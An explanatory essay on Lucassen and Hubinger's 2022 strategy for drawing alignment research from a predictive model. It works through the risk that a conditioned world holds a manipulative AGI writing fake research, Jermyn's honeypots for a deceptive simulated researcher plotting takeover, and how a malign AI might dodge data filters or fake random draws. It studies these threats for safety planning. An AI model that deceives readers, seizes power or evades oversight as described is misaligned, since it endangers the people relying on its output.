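# "Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models" (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022): getting alignment research from a predictive model

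## What did the post propose, and what danger did it set out to manage?

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, by James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger, is an essay on how people might use a very capable language model to make progress on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what their makers intend. It appeared on 1 September 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work. Lucassen wrote it under Hubinger's mentorship, and Adam Jermyn and Johannes Treutlein helped through discussion.

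A good enough model of text could predict what people would write in circumstances that never arose. Researchers could therefore describe a world that took alignment seriously, have the model predict that world's research papers, and use them in ours. But a world with far better alignment research than ours is improbable, which makes unusual explanations for it more plausible. For example, a hostile AI might secretly control that world and have written the papers to manipulate whoever reads them. Lucassen and Hubinger ask how to get useful research out of the model while keeping that explanation unlikely.

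### Prompts as conditions

Developers train a language model on a large amount of text, most of it from the internet, adjusting the model until it gives high probability to the words that come next. A user then supplies the start of a text, called the prompt, and the model continues it one word or part of a word at a time.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue that predicting text very well takes some model of the world behind it, since what people write depends on what goes on around them. They compare the training data to pictures from a camera, because the internet records part of the world and the model learns to predict that recording. They call such a system a "predictive model"; the 2022 essay uses the term "generative model".

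On this view a prompt is a condition in the sense of probability theory. The model treats the prompt as an observation, gives more weight to the states of the world that would make such an observation likely, and predicts what text would follow in those. With w for a possible world, and the sum running over all of them:

P(text | prompt) = Σ P(w | prompt) × P(text | w, prompt)

The 2022 essay focuses on a danger in the first factor, the weights on the possible worlds. An observation can shift those weights for the past as well as the future. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly in the ground yesterday. The same kind of inference can lead the model to predict a world in which an AI took control years ago and hid the fact.

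Small changes to a prompt already had visible effects on the models of the time. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated text stating that no single solution exists. When Hubinger and colleagues put "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is the Alignment Research Center) before the same title, the model generated a report that presented a full solution. As they concede, the second prompt had produced a prediction of an article that *claims* to solve alignment, and nobody could tell whether it was the best the model could produce.

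Lucassen and Hubinger propose building a much longer prompt from invented documents. To condition the model on a world with global coordination on alignment, they would write press statements, news stories and research publications in which everyone has suddenly agreed that alignment matters and that all should work on it. The prompt ends with the title of a survey paper, "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030", and the model writes the paper. If all goes well, the paper correctly summarizes the first ten years of a global alignment project.

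They call this a simulation of the other world, though the plan only requires the model to predict text as if it came from there. Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to represent the writer's surroundings in some detail and distant events coarsely.

The prompt fixes only the documents. Press statements about coordination are evidence of coordination, but they would also appear in a world where someone had staged it all. No amount of invented news can completely rule that out, because a sufficiently powerful forger could have produced any of it.

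### Jermyn's two posts and an early objection

The strategy was already a few months old when the post appeared. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022), another essay that Hubinger mentored, credits it to Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models as simulators. The more direct forerunners are two posts by Jermyn.

Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) began from a question Hubinger asked about a language model that remains a good model of the world under any condition. If some prompt makes the model play Alice, "the world's best alignment researcher", and her answers look helpful, could other conditions reveal whether she is deceptive? Alice might be what she seems, an overconfident human who happened to do well on the test, or a misaligned AI playing along until it can seize power.

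To guard against mere overconfidence, Jermyn proposed adding evidence of Alice's ability to the prompt, for instance that she had solved 47 open problems and that proof-checking programs and respected researchers had confirmed the solutions. To guard against deception, the post proposes honeypots, which are scenarios that reward a misaligned AI for revealing itself. In the crudest one, humanity has committed to giving its military hardware and factories to any AI that passes a certain test, even though this would greatly harm humans. An aligned AI would decline the offer. The experimenters would then have the model predict what people in that world observe, to learn whether Alice had taken over. Alice might find an unconditional surrender suspicious, so in a later version one desperate country makes the offer in exchange for help against an enemy. Jermyn preferred to keep these prompts short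 because every extra detail gives Alice another chance to notice something wrong.

Honeypots catch only open betrayal, and a patient Alice could steer humanity towards her own ends over a million years, so subtly that each step looked like a human choice. Jermyn therefore also suggested leaving Alice out and predicting what human researchers would produce given plenty of time. In the prompt for this, humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and spends 2% of its income on alignment. After 2,000 years of this, researchers produce a textbook on aligning superhuman AI, with proofs, which others spend a further century checking. The prompt ends where the textbook should begin. Jermyn proposed sampling several textbooks from slightly different histories and comparing them.

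In the comments below the post, Jermyn guessed that a world which outlawed simulations might have a powerful religion that distrusts computers, and that such a world would be odd but could still solve alignment. Lucassen thought another history was more likely, in which a deceptive AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most intellectual work at human level or above) took over a few years earlier and now stages "weird dances", strange events meant to make people in our position simulate that world. Lucassen reasoned that we assume our present world is safe, but a future that is very unlikely given our present gets more of its total probability from other pasts, and some of those contain an AGI.

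Lucassen tied the worry to the thesis of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The Solomonoff prior is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the short ones. The thesis is that some of those programs contain intelligent beings who shape the output to influence whoever relies on it. Jermyn answered that a preference for short programs is irrelevant here, since a language model gets its prior from its training data, and asked why the dances should be likelier to come from an AGI than from humans doing something unusual. Jermyn's first point seems right, but the worry does not need the Solomonoff prior. It requires only that the model gives an AGI some small probability and that an AGI would bring about the strange condition far more reliably than people would. The September essay explicitly assumes the second of these.

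Jermyn published a follow-up on 21 July 2022, thanking Lucassen among others for discussion. It drops the assumption that the model can handle every condition. A model that has learned from our history might put aeroplanes into a world that never industrialised, so Jermyn limited conditions to events after the training data ends, mostly in the near future. One could ask the model for the Alignment Forum as it will look in five years, or for a note dated 2027 and titled "What I wish we had worked on 5 years ago". A mild condition, such as an American ban on exporting machine-learning chip designs, might delay AGI and let one safely ask about times further ahead.

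The follow-up also describes two ways of ending up with a deceptive AGI. One is to ask for research from too far in the future, since there is a decent chance that such an AGI will exist in fifty years. The other is to ask for something too unlikely, such as an apparently perfect solution to alignment next year. Reducing one risk can increase the other, because a deadline near enough to rule out new AGIs also makes a great discovery by then less plausible.

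### Why an AGI in a predicted world would care about ours

A request for outstanding work can by itself suggest that the author is a machine. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, which would most likely have been played by exceptional humans in 1990 but almost certainly by a computer in 2022. However, a chess program has no stake in who reads the game afterwards, so the example does not explain why an AGI that had won control of its own world would bother to write research papers for another.

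Lucassen and Hubinger illustrate the danger with a joke in which a villainous AGI, having just gained many galaxies, spends a thousand years on fake alignment research. The effort is well worth it to the AGI because, however real its world appears, it cannot rule out that it is living inside somebody's prediction. It knows that people in worlds without an AGI have reason to consult predictive models, and it can guess what they will ask for. If it makes its own world match the request, those people may receive its text in place of human research. The text could be, for example, a design for an AGI that looks like the work of careful scientists but serves the villain's goals once someone builds it.

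Even an AGI certain that it is real might do the same. Lucassen and Hubinger mention evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere choose, and so do them favours, expecting them to do likewise. They also mention the counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which an agent pays money now because a policy of paying would have earned it more if things had turned out differently. An AGI that reasons this way could stage research for the sake of worlds in which it does not exist.

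The danger does not require a real AGI to exist, because the reader receives manipulative text whenever the model predicts what a manipulative AGI would write. The imitation would be imperfect, but Hubinger and colleagues note that nobody should trust even a human researcher who was trying hard to act as a malign superintelligence would. The danger requires only that some misaligned AGIs would take an interest in distant readers and that the model assigns those AGIs some probability.

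### The assumptions

Lucassen and Hubinger's first assumptions are about the model. They assume that it is capable enough for the plan to work and that its abilities carry over well enough to unfamiliar cases. Its only objective is to predict each text as well as it can, and it does this myopically, meaning it never makes a worse prediction now to make later text easier to predict. They also assume that it has learned a detailed picture of the world, which it updates on the prompt and then uses to write the continuation.

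The remaining two assumptions about the model each prevent a specific problem. The first is that the model cannot consider the hypothesis that outsiders, such as aliens, are simulating its whole world. If it could, it might start to predict what those outsiders would want it to see. The second is that the model assumes no human will ever read the output of any copy of itself inside the predicted world. Otherwise its predictions could become self-fulfilling, and, as Hubinger and colleagues observe, a model that believes it is predicting its own output can count anything it writes as correct.

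Nothing in the method ensures that the model has no goals beyond prediction. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* treats the absence of such goals as part of what it means to be a generative model, which holds a prior over worlds and does not act on preferences as an agent does. But training a network to predict text does not guarantee that it works this way inside. Hubinger and colleagues list "a deceptive agent trying to gain power in the world" among the possibilities for a powerful language model. If it were such an agent, the model itself could do the manipulating, whatever world the prompt described, and careful conditioning would not protect against this as it does against a dangerous author inside the prediction.

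Lucassen and Hubinger allow some chance that our world already contains a misaligned, manipulative AGI. In that case everything is lost anyway, so they plan only for a "natural" world, meaning one with no manipulative AGI. This assumption does not change the model, which still assigns some probability, learned from its training data, to such an AGI already being at work. Conditioning the model on something unlikely raises that probability.

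Lucassen and Hubinger also assume that the AGI in the predicted world knows we run simulations and wants to spread its influence to us. It can foresee what conditions we will set and arrange events to meet any of them with probability close to 1, a figure the post's odds calculation depends on. It can also foresee which parts of the text we will read and fill them with manipulation so effective that reading the output of a single manipulative world is fatal.

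That last assumption is deliberately harsh. Jermyn's textbook came with proofs that its readers would check by machine, but under this assumption no one survives long enough to check. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume the same, arguing that hardly anything one would want from a powerful AI can be formally proved and that a checking procedure may itself have flaws. The assumption also simplifies planning, because a simulation's safety then depends only on the probability that its world is natural.

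### Three ways to fail

Lucassen and Hubinger start from two ways humanity could lose even without simulations. Timeout risk is the chance that AGI arrives before anyone has implemented a working alignment method. Downside risk is the chance that one's own attempt to build or use an AGI ends in catastrophe. The example they have in mind is a failed "pivotal act", a drastic step meant to end the danger from AI for good. Ordinary strategy trades one risk against the other. People who fear running out of time favour earlier and bolder action, while those who fear a botched attempt favour moderation, transparency and regulation.

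Conditioning a predictive model adds simulation risk, the chance that the output comes from a world with a manipulative AGI. The AGI may be there from the start, as the explanation for an unlikely condition, or it may arise later if the simulated history runs too long. A thousand years of history under weak conditions would probably produce one, while ten years might not. Lucassen and Hubinger acknowledge that simulation risk is a kind of downside risk, but they treat it separately because it was close to zero in 2022, when nobody was running such simulations. Because it was so low, they propose accepting some simulation risk to reduce whichever of the other two risks is large. For example, a user might ask the model for a paper with an alignment solution that several named experts approve with high confidence. If the simulated world has no manipulative AGI, the paper has passed competent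 review, and acting on it carries much less downside risk than acting on one's own plan. But if there is such an AGI, it has written both the paper and the approval.

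## How unlikely a scenario can one safely ask for?

In the comments on *Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen wanted to simulate only worlds that are "decently probable given today's state". The September essay calculates how probable those worlds need to be from two numbers: n, the probability the model gives to a natural world before anyone applies a condition, and c, the probability that the condition comes about in a natural world.

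### From a condition to a risk

Suppose n is 0.9, so that of 1,000 possible worlds, 900 are natural and 100 contain a manipulative AGI. The researchers want a world in which some ambitious alignment project succeeded, which happens in one in ten natural worlds. The condition then holds in 90 natural worlds and in all 100 of the others, where the AGI is assumed to bring it about. The model's text comes from one of these 190 worlds, and the chance that it is a natural one is 90/190, or about 0.47.

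Bayes' rule gives the same result for any n and c:

P(natural | condition) = nc / (nc + 1 − n)

Odds, meaning the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite, are often easier to work with. Before conditioning, the odds of a manipulative AGI are (1 − n)/n, here 1 to 9. Conditioning multiplies them by 1/c, here 10, which raises them to 10 to 9. Halving the probability of the condition doubles the odds of manipulation.

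This update is the same whatever the condition is about. Asking for a disaster that destroyed the world's chip factories, rather than for a research breakthrough, does make a new AGI less likely to appear during the simulated history, because the disaster would slow down AI. But as Hubinger and colleagues point out, no condition about the future can reduce the risk below the model's probability that a superintelligent AI already exists, because such an AI could fake the evidence of the disaster too.

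So a great deal depends on n. Lucassen and Hubinger assume that our world is natural, so n is the probability that a simulation is natural given that assumption, not the probability that our world is safe. A model with thorough information about our world could rule out a hidden AGI and would put n close to 1. A model with less information could not rule one out and would put n lower. Hubinger and colleagues think this uncertainty could be considerable by the time anyone has built such a powerful predictor, if only because the model would lack information about what other AI laboratories had made.

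Developers could try to raise n by changing the training data. Lucassen and Hubinger consider leaving out material that makes a manipulative AGI seem likely, and Hubinger and colleagues consider training only on data from an earlier period, when such an AGI was less plausible. Either way, the model learns from less data and may no longer be capable enough to produce the research.

### Simulating a plan or carrying it out

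People with a promising plan can carry it out, with chance c of success, or they can condition the model on the plan having succeeded and copy the result. With n = 0.9 and c = 0.1, conditioning the model gives them about a 0.47 chance of success, compared with 0.1 for carrying out the plan. With n = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the chances are about 0.50 and 0.01.

The gain is so large because conditioning discards all the natural worlds in which the plan failed. A long shot will most likely fail if someone carries it out, but simulating it goes wrong only in the manipulated worlds, which are few if n is high. Simulation can multiply the chance of success by at most n/(1 − n), a limit it approaches when c is very small. This limit is 99 for n = 0.99, 9 for n = 0.9, and 1 for n = 0.5, where simulation offers no gain.

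For the exact boundary, set the chance from simulating above the chance from carrying the plan out:

nc / (nc + 1 − n) > c, which simplifies to c < 2 − 1/n

When n is 0.9, simulating is better for any plan with less than about an 89% chance of success. When n is 0.6, the boundary drops to 33%, and when n is 0.5 or less, simulating is never better.

In 2022 Lucassen and Hubinger thought that n was probably above 0.5 and c below 0.5, and that we should therefore probably simulate. (Some values in that range favour carrying out the plan instead, which is slightly better at n = 0.6 and c = 0.4, for example.) They allowed for two exceptions, a really good plan and a model whose training data had to be so recent that n fell below 0.5. Hubinger and colleagues adopted the result in 2023, writing that conditioning can do much better than hoping when the model's probability of an existing malign superintelligence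 is well under 50%.

In the formula, a natural simulation always leads to success, though Lucassen and Hubinger write only that guaranteed success "hopefully" follows. But the simulated researchers might be wrong, or their paper might arrive too late to matter. If a natural simulation yields a usable solution only half the time, the boundary for n = 0.9 falls from 0.89 to 0.39, and simulating is no longer worthwhile if n is below two thirds.

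The comparison also treats every failure as final. A manipulated simulation is final by assumption, but people whose plan fails in the real world may have time to try something else. Suppose again that n is 0.9 and c is 0.1, and that people whose plan fails still have a 0.5 chance of succeeding some other way. Their total chance without the simulation is then 0.55, which is higher than 0.47. A fair comparison would be between the simulation and the best strategy that doesn't use it.

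### The lower limit

Lucassen and Hubinger propose never conditioning on an event whose probability is lower than the probability of a manipulative AGI multiplied by the probability that some other strategy succeeds.

The product of two odds is a strange thing to compare with a probability, but it follows from the update. After the condition, the odds that the world is natural are c × n/(1 − n). The simulation can succeed only in a natural world, so these odds have to be higher than the odds of success by other means. Rearranged:

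c > (1 − n)/n × odds(success by other means)

With n = 0.9, the odds of a manipulative AGI are 1/9. An alternative that succeeds 20% of the time has odds of 0.25, so the limit is 0.25/9, or about 0.028. A condition with that probability gives a natural world 20% of the time, which matches the alternative's success rate. If the alternative is to carry out the same plan one would have simulated, the rule becomes c < 2 − 1/n again.

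The rule is correct, but the post's note explaining it is loosely worded. The note says the update takes the odds of a manipulative AGI "to below O(success)", but the update raises those odds and lowers the odds of a natural world to below the odds of success. In the example, the odds of manipulation rise from 1/9 to 4, a probability of 80%, which is also the alternative's chance of failure.

The limit is lower for people who have less to lose. This table gives the lowest probability worth considering for several values of n and several alternatives:

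| n | Alternative succeeds 5% of the time | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.035 | 0.17 | 0.67 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

Hubinger and colleagues, citing the post, use a simpler minimum probability. If a condition is less probable than the existence of a malign superintelligence, one should expect the output to come from that superintelligence. This minimum nearly matches the 50% column, since it marks the point where a manipulated world becomes more likely than a natural one. Lucassen and Hubinger's rule lets people with poor prospects ask for less likely scenarios. Someone whose alternative succeeds only 20% of the time could still gain from a simulation that is manipulated in three cases out of four.

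A simulation at the limit has no advantage, and Lucassen and Hubinger do not expect anyone to need to go near it. Going near it would take "extraordinary confidence in the accuracy of your forecasts". They describe each simulation as giving up an unknown fraction of one's future selves to a doom nobody can see, to improve the chances of the rest.

Users' forecasts could easily be wrong, because the outcome depends on the probabilities the model assigns. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that understands international politics better than its users do and assigns a major nuclear war a very low probability. Users who thought such a war fairly plausible would be asking for a far less likely scenario than they realised. Suppose n is 0.9, the alternative succeeds 20% of the time, and the users put c at 0.05. They expect a natural world with probability 0.31 and go ahead. If the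 model's value for c is 0.01, the true probability is 0.08. For future events, users should be able to check the model's probability beforehand. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be much harder for an altered version of the present.

### Choosing a condition

A plan that is likely to work before anyone builds an AGI is mostly a good plan for both simulation and real life. Lucassen and Hubinger therefore recommend ordinary strategic thinking, and add some guidelines for cases where simulation and real life call for different plans.

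In a simulated world, someone only has to write the solution down, even if nobody there can ever use it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an all-out nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. With civilisation set back, the researchers could work for a long time with little risk that someone builds an AGI, though they might be unable to do anything with their results. Starting such a war would be monstrous, but conditioning on one could work well if the model doesn't assign it too low a probability. Because writing the solution down is enough, c can also differ between the two sides of the earlier comparison, since the chance that someone writes down a solution can be much higher than the chance that someone uses it in time.

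On the other hand, we can only get text out of a simulation. If a plan's main achievement is a treaty, a larger research community or the unspoken skill of an experienced scientist, simulating the plan doesn't give us any of these. Writing might preserve some of their value, and Lucassen and Hubinger suggest asking for a manual on AI policy that worked or a long interview with a great researcher.

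The condition should also be the broadest one that is sufficient for the result. Working out the details of a project helps with planning, because it makes the project's likelihood easier to judge, but each detail added to the condition lowers c. If a project has a one-in-five chance of getting funded, and half of that probability involves one particular government, naming the government doubles the odds of manipulation and gains nothing. Jermyn had already written conditions this way in *Conditioning Generative Models*, where the last honeypot defines harm to humans by a list of bad outcomes joined with "or". Jermyn left the rest to the model, which fills in whatever is most probable.

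Broad conditions are hard to write as documents because a news story, for example, has to report something specific. Lucassen and Hubinger wonder whether developers could train in an "omniscient narrator", a way to tell the model facts about the world directly. A method that Hubinger and colleagues propose for a different problem is a partial substitute. A second AI judges whether an observation has some property, such as containing a dog, and the user conditions on that judgment rather than on a particular picture.

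Hindsight may help find conditions that are both useful and fairly probable. For example, researchers in 2035 could take a model trained on data up to 2030 and condition on their younger selves having followed a plan they now know would have worked. Lucassen and Hubinger think this would work best where people chose a research agenda that failed over one that would have succeeded, for more or less accidental reasons. In such cases, the better choice was never very unlikely. The training data would have to end before the choice was made. Otherwise, Hubinger and colleagues warn, the model might explain a past that contradicts its training data as fiction or as the work of a deceptive superintelligence.

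Hubinger and colleagues add that there is never a benefit to asking for more than the model can produce. A prompt for a complete solution to alignment is very improbable whether or not the model could write one. If it could not, the user takes on the risk of manipulation without getting better research. They suggest listing conditions from most to least likely and trying them in order until the output stops improving.

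### Would choosing at random help?

On rereading the post, Jermyn noticed how much depends on the assumption that the AGI can meet any condition with probability close to 1. If the AGI has to guess what we will ask for, and guesses correctly with probability p, the condition multiplies the odds of manipulation by p/c instead of 1/c. When p is smaller than c, the condition is evidence against a manipulative AGI.

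Jermyn thought that researchers could bring this about on purpose. They could think of ten conditions that would all work and pick one at random. Even an AGI that knew the whole list could do no better than pick one too, so p would be at most 0.1. There might be far more than ten such conditions, since perhaps any of a thousand weather patterns would push the simulated world's politics in a useful direction.

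Lucassen replied with an example in which a helpful event has a probability of 1/4 in a natural world. Conditioning on that event multiplies the odds of manipulation by four. If the researchers instead choose at random among four such events, only one of which can happen, the AGI guesses their choice a quarter of the time. The chosen event happens just as often naturally, so conditioning on it doesn't change the odds of manipulation. But four mutually exclusive events with a probability of 1/4 each cover every possibility, so one of them would have happened anyway, and the researchers could have had the same help without a condition.

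If the four events have a probability of 1/8 each, they cover only half the possibilities, and conditioning on them achieves something. The AGI still guesses the chosen event a quarter of the time, twice as often as that event happens naturally, so the odds of manipulation double. The researchers could have got the same result by conditioning on "one of these four events happens", which has a probability of 1/2.

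This holds in general. Let there be k equally likely, mutually exclusive conditions with a total probability of X. Each has a probability of X/k in a natural world, and the AGI matches the chosen one with probability 1/k. The update is

(1/k) / (X/k) = 1/X

which is also the update from the single condition that one of them comes true. The number of conditions cancels out. Choosing among a thousand weather patterns is safer than always asking for the same one, but no safer than asking for any weather that has the desired effect.

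It doesn't help either if some conditions are more likely than others. Suppose the AGI brings them about at random, in the same proportions in which they occur naturally. Each condition is then 1/X times as likely in a manipulated world as in a natural one, so no method of choosing among them can improve on that ratio.

If the conditions are compatible, the AGI can meet all of them at once, so it doesn't need to guess which one was chosen. With four independent conditions of probability 1/8, asking for one chosen at random multiplies the odds of manipulation by eight. Asking for at least one of the four, which has a probability of about 0.41, multiplies the odds by only 2.4.

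Jermyn accepted the reply and concluded that one should use the least specific condition that works. Lucassen agreed, but wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on random choice, in case it offered a benefit without a drawback in more complicated situations.

Lucassen's reply concerns only the uncertainty researchers create by choosing at random. An AGI might also fail to match a condition because it misjudges us or lacks the power to arrange it. The lower limit is then multiplied by p, so with p = 0.5 the earlier 0.028 drops to 0.014. Hubinger and colleagues make this point in a footnote, and elsewhere call the assumption that a malign AI can match every condition exactly "clearly not fully true". They expect the error to work in our favour.

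The strategy seems to depend on the AGI being unable to predict prompts perfectly. A prompt made of invented press statements conditions the model on their exact wording, which a natural world has only a minuscule chance of producing. If an AGI could foresee that wording, every long prompt would lead to a manipulated world. The calculation works only if the AGI is no more likely than chance to produce the incidental wording, so that the wording cancels out and leaves the events the documents describe.

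A truly random number would be the ideal condition, because an AGI could not influence it, and p would equal c however small c was. Hubinger and colleagues considered using one to reach worlds where people ignore the model's output, so that its predictions cannot become self-fulfilling. People would commit to ignoring the output if a quantum random number generator produced a certain number, and the researchers would condition the model on that number. But the model can be conditioned only on a report of the number, and a deceptive AI might have hacked the generator or faked its use. Lucassen and Hubinger list a similar trick among their open questions, in which people commit to following some plan if a billion-sided die lands on 1. If an AGI can fake the roll and n = 0.9, a world with that result has about a nine in a billion chance of being natural.

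## How many simulations are worth running, and how should the work be divided?

An alignment effort that relies on a predictive model has to avoid timeout, downside and simulation risk all at once. If the three are independent, its chance of success is

P(success) = (1 − timeout) × (1 − downside) × (1 − simulation)

Suppose timeout risk is 0.5, downside risk 0.2 and simulation risk 0.01. The chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.99, or 0.396. If running more simulations lowers timeout risk by 0.1 and raises simulation risk by 0.1, the three risks have the same sum as before, but the chance of success rises to 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.89, or about 0.427.

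The trade is worthwhile because a manipulated simulation only matters when the effort would otherwise have succeeded, and half the time it would have run out of time anyway. At the starting point, reducing timeout risk by one percentage point offsets an increase of about two percentage points in simulation risk. The same reduction in timeout risk would leave the overall chance of success unchanged if it raised simulation risk to 0.175.

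Lucassen and Hubinger would first make any changes that lower one risk without raising the other. They would then reduce the larger risk in exchange for an equal increase in the smaller one until the two are equal. In the example, that happens at about 0.255 each, where the chance of success is 0.444.

### Four kinds of trade

Asking for a paper that named experts have approved lowers downside risk but raises simulation risk. Two other trades reduce timeout risk. Researchers can run several simulations in parallel, each on a different part of the problem, and combine the results themselves. This adds research capacity, but only for problems that can be divided. For a problem that needs one long chain of thought, they can instead condition on a world where somebody has years of uninterrupted time to think, and read the conclusions without waiting years. If such periods are valuable but very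 unlikely, Lucassen and Hubinger would consider running simulations in sequence, with each continuing the work of the one before.

Conversely, removing training data that makes a manipulative AGI seem likely lowers simulation risk but weakens the model, which raises the other two risks. Suppose the removal raises n, the model's initial probability of a natural world, from 0.9 to 0.95. For a condition with a probability of 0.1, the chance of a natural simulation rises from 0.47 to 0.66. The removal is worthwhile if the weaker model keeps at least 72% of the original's chance of producing usable research.

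Hubinger and colleagues discuss two ways to filter the training data. Developers could remove whatever makes the desired condition seem implausible, but the model might then learn to predict their filter. Or they could remove all text written by AIs, hoping the model learns that such text never appears in its data. A single AI-written document that got past the filter would contradict this, and a malign AI could get around the filter by manipulating humans into writing what it wanted.

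### A plan with two steps

Most plans have several steps, and researchers can simulate some and carry out others. Take a plan with an easy step that works 90% of the time and a hard step that works 10% of the time, independently of each other. With n = 0.9, the options are:

| Option | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Simulate both steps together | 0.448 |
| Carry out the easy step, simulate the hard one | 0.426 |
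| Simulate the steps separately | 0.422 |
| Carry out both steps | 0.090 |
| Simulate the easy step, carry out the hard one | 0.089 |

Of 1,000 possible worlds, 900 are natural, and both steps work in 81 of those. The 100 manipulated worlds also meet the condition, so a joint simulation is natural with probability 81/181. If the researchers carry out the easy step themselves and simulate only the hard one, the simulation is natural with probability 90/190, and the easy step works 90% of the time, so the overall chance of success is 81/190. The denominator is larger because it includes the nine natural worlds in which the hard step works but the easy one fails, which a joint simulation excludes.

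The same holds for any plan with two uncertain steps. Write c₁ and c₂ for the chances of the two steps and k for the odds of a manipulative AGI, (1 − n)/n. The chances of success are:

- simulating together: c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + k)
- carrying out step 1 and simulating step 2: c₁c₂ / (c₂ + k)
- simulating separately: c₁c₂ / ((c₁ + k)(c₂ + k))

Since c₁c₂ is smaller than c₂, simulating together always beats carrying out one step and simulating the other. Separate simulations are better than a joint one only if (c₁ + k)(c₂ + k) is smaller than c₁c₂ + k, which simplifies to

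c₁ + c₂ < 2 − 1/n

For n = 0.9 the limit is 0.89. The chances of the steps in the table add up to 1, which is above the limit, so the joint simulation wins. Two steps with a chance of 0.3 each are as unlikely to succeed together as the steps in the table, so a joint simulation still gives 0.448. But their chances add up to only 0.6, and separate simulations do better, at 0.533. Splitting the plan adds a second risk of simulating a manipulated world, but each simulation is conditioned on something less unlikely.

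This leaves three options that can be best, which Lucassen and Hubinger also list in their summary. Simulating the two steps separately is best if their chances add up to less than 2 − 1/n, carrying both out is best if the product of their chances is greater than 2 − 1/n, and simulating them together is best otherwise. The choice matters more for longer plans. With ten steps that each work 90% of the time, a joint simulation succeeds with probability 0.76, ten separate simulations with 0.31, and carrying out every step with 0.35.

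### Racing a deadline

So far we have treated a plan as either working or failing, but a plan can also work too late. Lucassen and Hubinger give a toy example, not a forecast, in which the current plan takes an average of 35 years to solve alignment and AGI arrives in an average of 25 years. Both times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 years.

If the two dates are independent, alignment comes 10 years too late on average, with a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 years, and has an 8% chance of coming first. Simulations that save five years of research raise this chance to 24%. Losing two thirds of that 24% to manipulation would bring the chance of success back to 8%, so the speed-up is worth a simulation risk of up to 67%.

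The same speed-up is worth much less to people who are already likely to succeed:

| Average time to alignment / AGI | Success without simulations | Five years faster | Highest simulation risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 / 25 years | 8% | 24% | 67% |
| 30 / 30 years | 50% | 76% | 34% |
| 25 / 35 years | 92% | 98% | 6% |

The speed-up adds the most percentage points in an even race. But the people in the first row can accept the most risk, because a manipulated simulation rarely makes them fail where they would otherwise have succeeded.

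The example keeps the date of AGI fixed. Hubinger and colleagues expect powerful predictive models to bring AGI closer, because people who want to build it can use them too. If the models also brought AGI forward by five years, the chance of success would still be 8%.

### When an AGI arises during the simulation

A simulated history can begin in a natural world and still produce a manipulative AGI later. If the model's forecast matches the toy example's, the chance that an AGI has appeared is about 0.1% after 10 simulated years, 2% after 15, 16% after 20 and 50% after 25.

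Simulating the whole 35-year project and asking for the finished solution does slightly worse than using no simulation if n = 0.9 and any AGI that arrives before the solution is manipulative and fakes one. Nearly every simulated world then contains an apparent solution, but only 7% of these are genuine, compared with an 8% chance of success without a simulation. Asking for the solution within 20 years lowers the genuine share below 1%, because human researchers almost never finish that early, while about a quarter of the worlds already contain an AGI.

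Hubinger and colleagues point out that the danger of predicting the future depends on how likely misaligned AIs were to appear in it anyway. Used naively, the method works only where things were already going to go well. The product formula above assumed that the risks were independent, but here simulation risk and timeout risk are high for the same reason. Lucassen and Hubinger list the correlation between simulation risk and the real world among their open questions.

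A short simulation avoids most of the problem. Simulating the next five years of ordinary research requires no unlikely condition, and in the toy forecast an AGI almost never appears that soon. The remaining risk is the 10% chance that the simulated world contained an AGI from the start. If reading this research saved the full five years, the chance of success would be 0.24 × 0.9, or about 22%.

Lucassen and Hubinger suggest simulating more tasks until the added risk outweighs the time saved. They would divide long tasks so that each run gets as much done as possible before an AGI becomes likely. They do not give an exact rule because the best division depends on too many factors, especially if the forecasts are not normally distributed.

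### Many runs and correlated risks

Making each simulation shorter means running more of them, and a single manipulated simulation is assumed to be fatal. If each run carries an independent 5% risk, ten runs carry a risk of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at roughly 1/p runs, where p is the risk per run, because by then one should expect to have encountered a deceptive AI. At a 5% risk per run, the limit is roughly 20 runs.

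The best number of runs also depends on what each run achieves. Suppose that in the toy example every run saves one year and carries an independent 5% risk. The chance of success rises from 8% to a peak of 35% at sixteen runs, then falls. After sixteen runs, people who have avoided manipulation have an 80% chance of solving alignment in time, so the risk of a seventeenth run would outweigh its benefit. Lucassen and Hubinger similarly argue that "just stop" becomes a better alternative with each run, and eventually the best one, because planners always assume that nothing has gone fatally wrong yet.

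If the risks are perfectly correlated, so that either all the runs are manipulated or none are, ten runs carry the same 5% risk as one. Sixteen runs in the toy example would then give a 76% chance of success.

Correlation can arise because the users know less than the model does. From the model's point of view, each run is an independent draw from its beliefs about the world. The users, however, are unsure what those beliefs are. Three cases with the same 5% risk for a single run show the difference:

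- The model gives every run a 5% chance of being manipulated. Ten runs carry a 40% risk.
- There is a 10% chance that the model puts the figure at one half, and otherwise it puts it at zero. Ten runs carry a 10% risk.
- There is a 5% chance that the model is certain of manipulation, and otherwise it is certain there is none. Ten runs carry a 5% risk.

The more the model knows compared with its users, the closer the situation is to the last case. Lucassen and Hubinger expect a capable model to know considerably more than its users about the state of the world, which would make repeated simulations safer than they look.

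A manipulative AGI has a reason to prevent this. If the model's only data about the world comes from the internet, an AGI can keep its traces off the internet to make a manipulated world harder to distinguish from a natural one. The model's average estimate of the danger stays the same, but it is less often confident either way, which moves the users back towards the first case. The AGI cannot hide completely, because it still has to bring about the events in the prompt. Lucassen and Hubinger leave open how much the model could learn about an AGI that otherwise hides.

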